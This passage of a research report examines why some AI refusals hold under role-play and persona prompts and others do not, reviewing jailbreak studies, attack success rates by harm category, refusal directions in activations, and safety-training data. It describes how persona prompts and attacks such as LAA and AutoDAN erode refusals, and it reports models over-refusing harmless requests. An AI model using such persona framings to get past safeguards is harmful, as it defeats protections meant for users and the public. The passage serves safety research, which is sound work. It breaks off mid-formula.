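# Training Coverage or Layered Character: Why Some AI Refusals Survive Role-Play and Others Do Not

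## How assistants learn to refuse, and what a change of character does

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies turn these models into chat assistants and train them to refuse some requests. For example, someone who asks for help making a bomb usually gets a short apology and perhaps an offer of something safer. Users and developers can also tell an assistant to answer as somebody else, such as a Socratic tutor, a vampire or a film villain. This instruction, called a persona prompt, changes the assistant's tone and opinions, and also which requests it refuses.

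A change of character weakens some refusals more than others. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and asked them unsafe questions. The models answered more of these questions in character than with no character assigned, in every category examined except discrimination. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same attack on the model Llama-2-7B throughout and varied only the personality described in its instructions. Two-thirds of the requests for terrorist content were blocked under every personality, compared with 12% of the requests for malicious software. This result is only suggestive, because there were just 12 requests for terrorist content and no personality produced a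 harmful answer without the attack.

Still, it seems that a model playing a single character can drop one refusal and keep another. Developers may have trained the surviving refusals harder, or those refusals may never have belonged to the character that the persona prompt replaced. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how a model comes to have a character and refusals.

### From predicting text to refusing requests

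Training starts with pretraining. Developers feed a neural network an enormous amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each token from the ones before it. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token, written $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_n)$. Olmo 3 is a useful example because its maker, the Allen Institute for AI, has published all the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining and two shorter stages on more specialized text took about 47 of the 56 days spent training the larger of the two Olmo 3 models.

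Pretraining produces a base model, which has no settled habit of answering questions. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions as if the text were an exam paper. But as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model*, it can write in many voices, because predicting a novel or a forum thread requires some model of what each speaker knows, wants and is likely to say.

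Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers begin with demonstrations, which are conversations that include a good answer, and train the model to predict that answer. They may then add preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to the same request, and train the model to make the better one more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The Olmo 3 recipe, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, has 2.1 million demonstrations and 150,000 preference pairs. One of its safety datasets, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of the demonstrations, or about half a percent. Only some of these concern dangerous requests. Others concern requests that are incomplete or that treat the model as a human being.

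A developer who taught only usefulness would get a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has had no refusal training. Such a model might still refuse occasionally, since some base models do. Refusal training takes effect quickly. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the smaller Olmo 3 model at each stage on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. The other 61% of its answers were not all refusals, because an answer counted as unsafe only if it gave real help, which a rambling continuation does not. The unsafe figure was 3.0% after the demonstrations and 3.9% after preference tuning and reinforcement learning, so nearly all of the reduction came from the demonstrations. Another version of the model skipped the demonstrations and went straight to reinforcement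 learning on general tasks. It gave unsafe answers 55.7% of the time, more than the base model.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI produces the refusals it trains its models on. Each safety-related request belongs to a category, such as illicit wrongdoing or privacy, that has a written policy. To make a demonstration, the developers attach the policy to the request and have a model reason about it and answer. A second model filters out unsafe answers. The developers then delete the policy from the request and train on what remains, so that the model learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

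Reward comes next. Older training scored the model on whether it correctly complied or refused. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to

$$r = h \times s,$$

where $h$ is the helpfulness of the answer and $s$ its safety, each between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer earns nothing however useful it is, and a bare "no" earns little. The model therefore has a reason to give the harmless part of an answer, or to suggest an alternative. One consequence is that a refusal in a recent model is often partial, which makes refusals harder to count.

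Other developers have the model produce much of its own training data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a recipe for safety training in many languages that builds harmful and benign prompts from templates. The model writes three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each benign one, and a special instruction forces it to write a refusal as well. Training uses demonstrations and preference tuning.

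Training includes benign prompts because a model trained only on refusals learns to refuse too much. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured this on an 8-billion-parameter model. After training on harmful prompts alone, the model refused 74–84% of harmless requests that looked like attacks. Mixing in an equal number of harmless look-alikes reduced this to 30–51%. It also raised the rate of successful attacks on one test, from 2.1% to 5.1% when the harmful prompts were the hardest ones and from 3.1% to 7.9% when they were chosen at random.

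Refusal training therefore consists of examples, and some categories of harm may get more of them than others. In this report, a category's coverage means both its density, the number of refusal examples it has, and its variety, the range of framings, voices and phrasings those examples span. A category can have high density but very little variety, for example when a developer fills in one template a thousand times.

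### The assistant as a character

For the model, a chat with an assistant is a script in which the user writes one part and the model continues the other. Post-training shapes the model's part until its lines come from a character who is helpful, honest and reluctant to do harm. This character is the assistant persona, and the model normally answers in its voice. Marks and colleagues distinguish the character from the network that writes it, as one would distinguish Hamlet from Shakespeare. A trait can therefore belong to either the character or the network.

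The vocabulary goes back to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). The paper describes a chatbot as playing whatever part its prompt and the conversation so far describe, drawing on the characters in its training text. The chatbot keeps a range of possible characters open instead of committing to one. The paper calls this "role-play all the way down", with no true voice of the model behind the parts.

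If that is right without exception, a new character should bring a new set of refusals. A persona prompt usually sits in the system message, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's first line. Luz de Araujo and colleagues write the model's reply at turn $t$ as

$$r_t = f_\theta(p,\, h_{t-1},\, u_t),$$

where $p$ is the persona prompt, $h_{t-1}$ the conversation so far, $u_t$ the user's new message and $\theta$ the weights. The persona prompt changes $p$ and leaves $\theta$ alone. Everything that refusal training did to the weights is therefore still there while the model plays a pirate. What changes is whether the new context brings it into play. The same researchers ran conversations of more than 100 rounds and found that the characters faded as the rounds went by, and that the models' refusals of unsafe questions rose again towards their usual level.

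A persona prompt also doesn't always replace the assistant completely. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts for 275 roles and had another model judge the results. Sometimes the model took on the role fully, sometimes it adopted a few of the role's traits but still described itself as an AI, and sometimes it did not take on the role at all. Professional roles such as lawyer tended to leave the AI identity in place. The researchers conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the assistant persona, but that still leaves some attachment. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models play a character less faithfully the less moral the character is. They do worst with traits such as deceit and manipulation, often substituting plain aggression.

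A refusal can survive role-play for different reasons, and the refusal rate alone cannot distinguish them. The persona prompt may have failed, so that the assistant is still the one refusing. Or the prompt may have worked, but the new character would also refuse, as a country doctor in a novel would if asked how to poison a well. Both explanations must be ruled out before the result suggests that the refusal does not depend on who is speaking.

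### What a refusal looks like inside the model

Researchers can also look for refusal in the network itself. As a model processes text, each layer of the network turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer. They then subtracted one average from the other:

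$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation at layer $l$ and token position $i$ when the model reads instruction $t$. This method, called difference in means, yields one candidate direction for each layer and position. The researchers chose the candidate that controlled refusal best as the refusal direction. In 13 open chat models, removing it made refusals of harmful requests much rarer, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. The direction is thus a cause of refusal, although *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that a single direction fully explains it. The results also don't show whether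 the direction is part of the assistant persona or works independently of it.

### Cause and location

The coverage explanation, in its simplest form, is that a refusal survives role-play when training made it strong enough. Some categories of request received more refusal examples, in more voices and framings. A pretraining taboo also strengthened some refusals. Characters and authors in ordinary text tend to avoid or condemn certain acts, and the model learned this tendency before anyone trained it to be an assistant.

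A difference in strength alone could explain why some refusals survive role-play and others do not. Suppose a model refuses one kind of request 99.9% of the time and another kind 99% of the time. The two look alike in a normal test, but their refusal margins, measured as the log-odds of refusal $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are far apart at 6.9 and 4.6. If a persona prompt lowers both margins by the same amount, say 5, the model still refuses the first kind of request 87% of the time, but the second only 40%. These figures are invented, but the point does not depend on them.

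The layered-character explanation holds that some safety behavior sits beneath the assistant persona, so a change of character doesn't affect it. Marks and colleagues describe one form this could take, a content filter that everything the model writes must pass through, whichever character is speaking. They also describe persona leakage, in which the assistant's traits appear in text the model writes as other characters. Under this explanation, the persona prompt never affects the refusals that survive, so no difference in margin is needed to account for them.

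Training coverage and layered character, as usually stated, can both be true of the same refusal, though people tend to present them as rival explanations. Coverage is a claim about what caused the refusal, and layering is a claim about where it sits in the model.

Suppose a developer writes ten thousand refusals of requests about nerve agents, in many languages, in fiction, and under system messages that assign other characters. Training on them favors refusal whichever character the model is playing, and the simplest way for the network to fit the data may be to learn a refusal that doesn't depend on the character. Both camps would then be right, because broad coverage would have produced a refusal in a layer beneath the persona.

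Training on ten thousand refusals written entirely in the assistant's voice might also produce a refusal that has a large margin but is still tied to the assistant character. It would survive a weak persona prompt but fail once a prompt replaced the assistant completely. A few hundred examples might produce a refusal that holds for every character, if training happened to generalize that way.

The fact that a refusal survives role-play doesn't by itself favor either explanation, and loose versions of both can't be proven wrong. Every trained refusal has some training history, so a supporter of the coverage explanation can always credit that history. And if "beneath the persona" just means "whatever survives a persona prompt", the layering explanation is true by definition.

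The coverage and layered-character explanations can be tested fairly only if each is stated precisely enough that it could turn out false. The coverage explanation then predicts that if two categories get refusal data equal in number and variety, and start with equally strong pretraining taboos, their refusals will weaken equally under the same persona prompt. Adding data for one category should then strengthen its refusals. The layered-character explanation predicts that a gap can remain even with equal data, depending on whether training tied each refusal to the assistant or to no character in particular. A refusal tied to no particular character should hold about as well when the model plays a convincing villain as when it plays a kindly librarian, while a refusal tied to the assistant should weaken as the assistant's other traits disappear.

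## Which refusals survive role-play, and how that is measured

Researchers measure refusal under role-play in two ways. Some give a model harmful requests while it plays a character and count the refusals. Others add an attack, meaning text designed to get past refusals, and test whether the character changes how often the attack works. Attacks can reveal differences between characters even when the model refuses every plain request, but the results then also depend on the attack.

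### One attack, several personalities

Park and colleagues tested three existing attacks on seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024, all small and mostly old by current standards. They prepared the attacks against each model in its default state, then kept the text of each attack fixed and changed only the system message, which described the model as open, conscientious, extraverted, agreeable or neurotic. GPT-4 graded the answers to 50 harmful requests from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success for the attack.

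The largest increase came from an attack called LAA, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to its next tokens. Against Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 2% of requests in the default state and on 58% when the system message described a conscientious person. Describing a personality sometimes lowered the success rate instead. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of an attack called AutoDAN fell from 54% to 2% when the system message described an agreeable person. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality gave a higher success rate than the default.

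These results are hard to predict from the descriptions. The conscientious person is cautious and thinks about consequences, which should, if anything, produce more refusals. The same description left AutoDAN's success rate against Llama-2-7B at 16% and lowered the success rate of PAIR, the third attack, from 4% to 2%. The agreeable person values morality and tries to do the right thing, so the fall to 2% with that description is less surprising. Everyday roles also had large effects. LAA succeeded against Llama-2-7B 10% of the time when the model was an executive assistant and 86% of the time when it was a creative writing coach.

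The jump from 2% to 58% was similar, from 1.5% to 54%, when the researchers extended the test to 520 requests from the same collection. But on two other collections, LAA never succeeded against Llama-2-7B under any personality. A stricter judge can't explain this, because the judge for those collections looked for stock refusal phrases, a method that counted 53% of failed attacks as successes when the researchers checked it against human labels.

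In the main tests, the models also always picked the most probable next token. When the researchers let Llama-2-7B pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, LAA's success rate in the default state rose to 20% and the differences between personalities shrank. The results also depended on how the personality description was worded. The original agreeable description lowered LAA's success rate against Llama-2-13B from 14% to 6%, but with ten paraphrases of it, the rate averaged 18%.

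To see what changed inside the model, the researchers recorded Llama-2-13B's activations just before each answer. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to separate attacks that would succeed from those that would fail. The probe scored 0.976 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It defines a direction in activation space, and the average position of requests along that direction under each personality correlated with that personality's attack success rate (r = 0.94).

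That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe that separates successes from failures will almost automatically place a personality with many successes further along the direction, and the calculation included only a handful of personalities. When the researchers applied the probe to 15 everyday roles that were not in its training data, the correlation was 0.61. System messages therefore seem to move the model along a direction related to refusal. But the researchers did not alter the activations to see whether refusals changed, as Arditi and colleagues did with their refusal direction, so the result doesn't show that movement along this direction causes refusals to change.

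### Which categories resisted

Park and colleagues compared kinds of harm using only Llama-2-7B and LAA. GPT-4o sorted the 520 requests into categories, and the researchers counted a request as blocked if the attack failed in the default state and under all five personalities. As noted earlier, 67% of the 12 requests for terrorist content were blocked, compared with 12% of the 162 for malicious software. For child endangerment, 60% of 10 requests were blocked. The other categories were illegal activities (122 requests), physical harm (72), disinformation (52), hate or harassment (38), privacy (21) and well-being (19). The researchers conclude that resistance is strongest where a request directly threatens human life.

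Eight of the 12 requests for terrorist content were blocked, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 86%. The interval for malicious software is about 8% to 18%, so the gap between those two categories is unlikely to be due to chance if the requests are not near-copies of each other. But the data don't establish that terrorist content ranks above child endangerment, and the top two categories contain only 22 requests in total.

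### Characters without an attack

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested models without an attack, using the 450 questions in XSTest. Some are unsafe, and others are safe but similarly worded, such as how to kill a Python script. At the start of a conversation, models playing a character answered more of the unsafe questions than usual and also refused more of the safe ones. The characters therefore made the models worse at telling safe questions from unsafe ones, as well as lowering their overall tendency to refuse.

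Discrimination was an exception, since playing a character did not make the models answer questions about it more often. This doesn't fit the idea that refusals survive where lives are at stake, because most questions about discrimination involve no threat to anyone's life.

In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as recipes and travel plans. Refusals of unsafe questions recovered in both. Late in the conversations, the models refused more unsafe questions in the interviews, even though the characters faded faster during ordinary tasks. This is the opposite of what we would expect if refusals recovered only because the characters were fading.

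This might suggest that models can recover their refusals while staying in character. But the models also refused more safe questions in the interviews, so perhaps they had become more likely to refuse any question. Sometimes a model had clearly dropped the character. After 102 rounds of interview as the vampire Lestat, the model Gemma 3 described itself as a safe and helpful AI assistant and would not say what kind of drug crack is.

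The judge recorded a refusal only if the model explicitly declined, so some of the apparent loss of safety may consist of characters joking or changing the subject. When a user asked a small Gemma 3 model playing Michael Scott, the hapless boss in *The Office*, how to snipe a politician, the model talked about exposing the politician's lack of connection with the people. That reply is harmless but did not count as a refusal. The gap between models with and without a character was smaller in larger models, though it remained in Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only closed model tested.

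### Larger models disagree

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 report results by category for larger or newer models. None repeats the design in which only the character changes, so they show which categories resist attacks in general. The closest to role-play is *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025), whose attacks wrap a request in a story. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) attacked ten very large models in multi-turn conversations. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models, five of them large, with eleven attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) attacked three of Anthropic's Claude models. The Claude figures below come from a method in which a second model keeps rewriting the request and pursues the most promising versions.

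| Test | Model | Success in a category tied to violence or child safety | Success in a comparison category |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jailbreak Mimicry* | GPT-OSS | Violence 55.6% | Hacking 93.1% |
| | Llama 3 | Violence 51.9% | Hacking 88.9% |
| | Gemini 2.5 | Violence 40.7% | Hacking 25.0% |
| *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* | MiniMax M2 | Violence 10% | Privacy 70% |
| Maple and colleagues | Eight open models | Violent crimes 16.7% | Intellectual property 22.7% |
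| Franco | Claude Opus 4.8 | Child safety 18.6% | Cybersecurity 11.4% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | Child safety 10.2% | Cybersecurity 0.6% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Child safety 5.5% | Cybersecurity 1.1% |

GPT-OSS, Llama 3 and MiniMax M2 fit the pattern in the Llama-2-7B results. Gemini 2.5 reverses it, but that could be chance, because there were only 27 requests about violence and the confidence intervals overlap. The results for the two older Claude models are harder to dismiss as chance. Child safety was the weakest of ten categories for both, and each figure is based on about 750 requests.

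Part of the conflict may come from how requests are labeled. Franco counts getting around age checks as a child-safety request, though most people would consider it less grave than others in that category. It was one of Opus 4.8's weakest points, with attacks succeeding 19.8% of the time across two methods. But a category's resistance can also change greatly between releases. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the attack success rate roughly halved for child safety but rose from 2.9% to 11.3% for criminal and economic requests. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which might explain the rise, but a stronger attacker should not have lowered the child-safety rate. A harm's severity therefore can't be the only thing that determines how well refusals hold.

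Differences between categories can also disappear when a model resists almost no attacks or almost all of them. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* found almost no difference between categories in its most vulnerable models, where nearly every attack worked. By contrast, Franco made 46,956 attempts against Fable 5 with fixed templates, some of them role-play, and only 17 succeeded, which leaves almost nothing to compare. Role-play still works in some settings, though. In the tests by Maple and colleagues, role-play and template attacks had the highest average success rate of any attack type, 35.7%.

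### Other causes of the same pattern

Deployed products often have safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explains that a different model, Opus 4.8, answers queries on some topics in place of Fable 5. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), separate classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into another model. Such a classifier could block a biology request whatever character Fable 5 was playing. A tester who found that no persona prompt weakened the refusal might then attribute it to a layer of the model beneath the persona, when it actually came from a safeguard elsewhere in the product.

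These safeguards also change over time. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August. Tests before and after the change could show a drop in Fable 5's resistance to biology requests even if the model's weights had not changed.

Empty replies also complicate measurement, because they can't be harmful and so count in the model's favor. Fable 5 gave an empty reply to 44% of the attack prompts that Franco used to compare the three models, against 9% for Opus 4.8. Among prompts that did get an answer, the rewriting attack worked about equally well on both models, 9.7% of the time for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. The figures don't show whether the model or something around it produced the empty replies. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by running an open model themselves.

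A model may also fail to do harm because it lacks the knowledge. The Llama-2-7B test counted only a score of 10 as a success, so an answer that complied but was vague or wrong counted as a failed attack. A 7-billion-parameter model might be able to write a simple malicious program but have little useful information for a terrorist. If so, its lack of knowledge would make it look resistant to requests for terrorist content.

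Attacks can also reduce a model's skill, which makes it harder to tell refusal from inability. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance under attack, compared with 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6. Performance fell more on tasks that needed reasoning than on those that needed only recall. One check is to put the same requests to a helpful-only version of the model. If that version can't answer a request either, the request can't be used to measure refusal.

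When a second language model writes the attacks, it may refuse to write some of them. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested each model with only five conversations and lost three turns against Gemini 3.1 Pro this way, which made Gemini look more resistant. An attacking model would probably refuse the most harmful requests most often, which would make those categories look the safest. LAA doesn't use a second model to write its attacks, so this can't explain the Llama-2-7B results. Franco also avoided the problem by using attacking models that don't refuse.

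Judges make mistakes too, and disagree with one another. Franco had five models judge the same 6,840 apparent successes, and the share they judged harmful ranged from 20% to 66.5%. The study counted a success only when at least four of the five judged it harmful. The automated judge that Maple and colleagues used labeled 16.4% of harmful answers safe and 37.9% of safe answers harmful.

The judge can't be wrongly flagging more than a third of safe answers of every kind, because it flagged only 1.56% of answers about violent crime when there was no attack. Most of its false alarms must come from the odder answers that attacks produce. This makes the attacks look more effective than they are, and the differences between categories look smaller than they are.

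A more careful design can remove some of these problems. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) keeps only requests that the model refuses without role-play, because otherwise there is no refusal for role-play to reverse. It also counts harmful answers separately from other non-refusals, which would include Michael Scott's remarks about the politician.

### When nearly every request is refused

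The last problem remains even if the judge is perfect and the model is fully capable. Refusal rates near 100% can hide very different refusal margins. A margin $m$ converts back to a refusal rate $p$ by

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose one category has a margin of 8 and another a margin of 4, perhaps because the first had more refusal training. A persona prompt then lowers both by 5.

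| | Margin before | Refusals before | Margin after | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 8 | 99.97% | 3 | 95.3% |
| Category B | 4 | 98.2% | −1 | 26.9% |

Before the persona prompt is added, a tester would have trouble telling the two categories apart, because there is a 65% chance that the model refuses all 24 requests in category B. With the prompt, the model still refuses nearly everything in category A but answers most requests in category B. The prompt weakened both sets of refusals by exactly the same amount, although a tester could naturally conclude from these results that it had affected only category B.

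If the refusals in category A were independent of the persona, the refusal rate would stay at 99.97% instead of falling to 95.3%. A small test can't detect that difference. The Llama-2-7B test included 12 requests for terrorist content, and a model with a 95.3% refusal rate has a 56% chance of refusing all 12. Uneven survival therefore does not by itself show that a model's character is layered.

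Real persona prompts or attacks may not lower every margin equally. The results from Maple and colleagues allow a rough check, using the log-odds of a safe answer instead of the log-odds of refusal. The eleven attacks together lowered this margin from 4.1 to 1.6 for violent crimes, but only from 1.5 to 1.3 for hate, so the category with the larger starting margin lost more. The starting figure for violent crimes is uncertain because it comes from three unsafe answers out of 192, but twice as many would still leave a drop of 1.8. False alarms are a more serious concern, because they would pull both categories towards the same rate and lower the larger margin most.

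In *Automating Deception* (2025), earlier turns of conversation made attacks on GPT-4o about 12 percentage points more successful on average, but made attacks that sought offensive content less successful. An equal drop in every category's margin can't explain this, because it would make no category safer. The experiment changed the conversation and not the character, so it doesn't show that persona prompts also affect categories differently. To test that, researchers would have to compare how far the margins of different categories move under the same persona prompt, in a model whose refusal training they control.

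## Refusal training that is denser and more varied in some categories

If a developer writes more refusals for terrorism than for malicious software, the coverage explanation predicts that the terrorism refusals will hold up better in role-play. Greater density could cause this by raising the refusal margin, and greater variety could cause it by reducing how much of that margin a persona prompt removes.

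### What number and variety would each do

How much a refusal example changes the model depends on how probable the refusal already was. If the model refuses with probability $p$, the usual training loss is $-\ln p$, and its slope with respect to the margin $m$ is

$$\frac{d(-\ln p)}{dm} = -(1-p) = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

Training on a request that the model refuses half the time therefore pushes the margin up 50 times as hard as training on one it already refuses 99% of the time. In a toy model where training changes only the margin, the margin grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of examples, so ten times as many examples add about 2.3. Offsetting a persona prompt that lowers the margin by 5 would take about 150 times as many. Real networks are more complicated, but the toy model shows why repeating similar refusals is an inefficient way to make them robust.

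Varied training data keeps a network from relying on a rule that is too narrow. Suppose every harmful request in the training data is a plain question to the assistant. A network could fit that data with a broad rule, "refuse harmful requests", or a narrow one, "refuse harmful requests asked as plain questions to the assistant". Nothing in the data favors the broad rule. If the network learns some of each, a margin of 8 might consist of 3 from the broad rule and 5 from the narrow one, and a persona prompt would remove the 5. If the data includes refusals in many framings, the narrow rule no longer fits all of it, so more of the margin has to come from the broad rule.

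The training data also need to include harmless requests in the same framings. Otherwise the network can learn to refuse a request just because it comes with an elaborate story.

A model playing a smuggler predicts what the smuggler would say, and refusals in the assistant's voice are only indirect evidence about that. Training on role-play examples in which the smuggler refuses the request changes the prediction directly. A developer could instead train the model to drop the character and refuse as the assistant, and that refusal would also survive a persona prompt.

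A category with thousands of near-identical refusals should therefore have a large margin on plain requests but lose much of it in role-play, while one with fewer but more varied refusals might have a smaller margin on plain requests and keep most of it.

### An early version of the idea

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why attacks get past refusals. The first, competing objectives, is that developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attack can set the first two goals against the third. The second, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand and answer some requests that it has never learned to refuse.

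The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which were leading models at the time. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 in a set adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. The developers had used examples like these to inform their safety training, so addressing a request in its plain form evidently did not ensure that the models would refuse it in other forms.

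Lack of variety in refusal training is the same problem as mismatched generalization. Role-play probably also involves competing objectives, because a persona prompt is an instruction and a refusal may break it. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not resolve this conflict, since it comes from what developers train models to do. But a refusal example set inside role-play addresses both problems, because it covers the new framing and shows the model which goal should take priority.

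### Number and variety pulled apart

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) comes closest to testing the number and variety of training examples separately. It trained the Llama-2-7B base model on 300,000 general examples with the refusals removed. It also gave different versions different safety data, drawn from four sets of 50,000 examples each: harmful direct, harmless direct, harmful reframed and harmless reframed requests. The reframed requests had been rewritten by another model using tactics collected from real users' attacks.

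| Safety data added | Attack success, direct requests | Attack success, reframed requests | Attack success, human-written attacks from another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| Direct, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| Reframed, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| Reframed, harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% |

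Training on direct requests almost eliminated harmful answers to direct requests but did little for reframed ones. Training on reframed requests had the opposite effect. The datasets were the same size, so the difference came from how closely the framings in training resembled those in the test. The 2.5% figure makes training on reframed requests look more effective than it is, because the reframed test requests came from the same process as the training data. On human-written attacks, which are a fairer test, training on reframed requests still led to far fewer harmful answers than training on direct ones (16.0% against 43.7%).

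Without the harmless examples, the model trained on reframed requests refused 54.8% of harmless reframed requests, compared with 2.8% with them. It also did much worse against the human-written attacks, at 44.3%. It may have learned to recognize one style of attack instead of the harm in the request, although leaving out the harmless examples also halved the safety data.

The number of safety examples still mattered. In a smaller version of the experiment, with 150,000 general examples, adding 2,000 safety examples made the model much safer, but it took up to 60,000 to get above 95% on a combined score for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. We would expect this large early gain and slow climb from the logarithm in the toy model.

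Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested role-play more directly in *TRIDENT*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmful requests in different framings, then tested it on requests presented through a persona. Before this training, the model gave an extremely harmful answer to 44% of the test requests. Training with a single rewriting method that did not involve personas raised the rate to 49% for one method and lowered it to 36% for another. Training with a mixture of six methods, including personas, lowered it to 9%.

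Part of that advantage may come from the examples' difficulty rather than their variety, because the researchers included a rewritten request in the mixture only if it got past Llama-3.1-8B's refusals.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) studied training that disturbs a model's activations instead of rewording its requests. It found that a small set of disturbances with distinct effects protected a model about as well as the complete set. A version trained on refusals without any disturbance fitted its training data best but was much easier to attack, so a model can learn its refusal examples almost perfectly and still have fragile refusals.

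More varied training data doesn't always help. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) trained guard models, separate models that flag unsafe behavior, on more diverse safety data. Detection improved for some unfamiliar failures but stayed the same or got worse for others. Guard models don't refuse anything themselves, so the result may not carry over to refusal training. But it is a reason to doubt that adding any kind of variety will protect against every new framing.

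### What happens when an old model sees the test

In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how far training on one set of harmful requests protects against another. Newer models had done better than older ones on HarmBench, a public set of 200 harmful requests, and the researchers wanted to know whether this was because the newer models had seen HarmBench in training. To simulate this, they fine-tuned two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench and attacked them with 13 methods. They also wrote new harmful requests and filtered out any that resembled HarmBench in wording or meaning.

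Averaged over both models and all the attacks, the attack success rate fell from 60.0% to 32.1% on HarmBench and from 58.7% to 32.6% on the new requests. The researchers report these drops as 27.9% and 26.1%, which are percentage points. The relative drops are 47% and 44%.

The two drops are probably nearly equal by accident. All 13 results for the fine-tuned Qwen model on the new requests are identical to those for the fine-tuned Mistral model on HarmBench, which looks like a copying error. The untrained Qwen model's average on the new requests is also 62.2% in one of the paper's tables and 51.8% in another. For Mistral alone, attack success fell by 35.4 points on HarmBench and 18.2 points on the new requests, which suggests that about half of the protection transferred, though this is only one model.

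Even this partial transfer is consistent with both explanations. A supporter of coverage can argue that the new requests probably involve the same broad kinds of harm as HarmBench, so the extra examples raised the margin for all of them. A supporter of layered character can reply that the training strengthened a general refusal mechanism that doesn't depend on the details of the request, and perhaps not on the character either. A model that had become more likely to refuse everything would produce the same numbers. To separate these accounts, the researchers would have needed to give some categories more data than others, or test the same requests under different characters.

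On HarmBench, the success rate of an attack that varies ready-made prompt templates fell from 87.5% to 6% against Qwen and from 74.5% to 0% against Mistral. For an attack that unfolds over several turns of conversation, it fell only from 78.5% to 60% against Qwen and from 76% to 58% against Mistral. The models had received extra training on exactly these requests, yet the protection depended heavily on how the requests arrived. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because most safety datasets consist of short, single-turn exchanges, which fits the coverage explanation.

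The fine-tuned models also remained easier to attack than two newer models, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which averaged 19.8% on HarmBench. The researchers credit better data curation, several stages of safety training and more testing by deliberate attack. But curation and testing also add coverage, so this gap doesn't count against the coverage explanation.

### Adding variety on purpose

Several groups have trained models to give the same refusal however a request arrives. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) used two copies of a model. A frozen copy, the teacher, sees a plain harmful request $x$, which it normally refuses. The copy in training, the student, sees the same request inside a role-play or another framing, $\tilde{x}$, and writes an answer $y$. For each token $y_t$, the method compares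 how probable the two copies find it:

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

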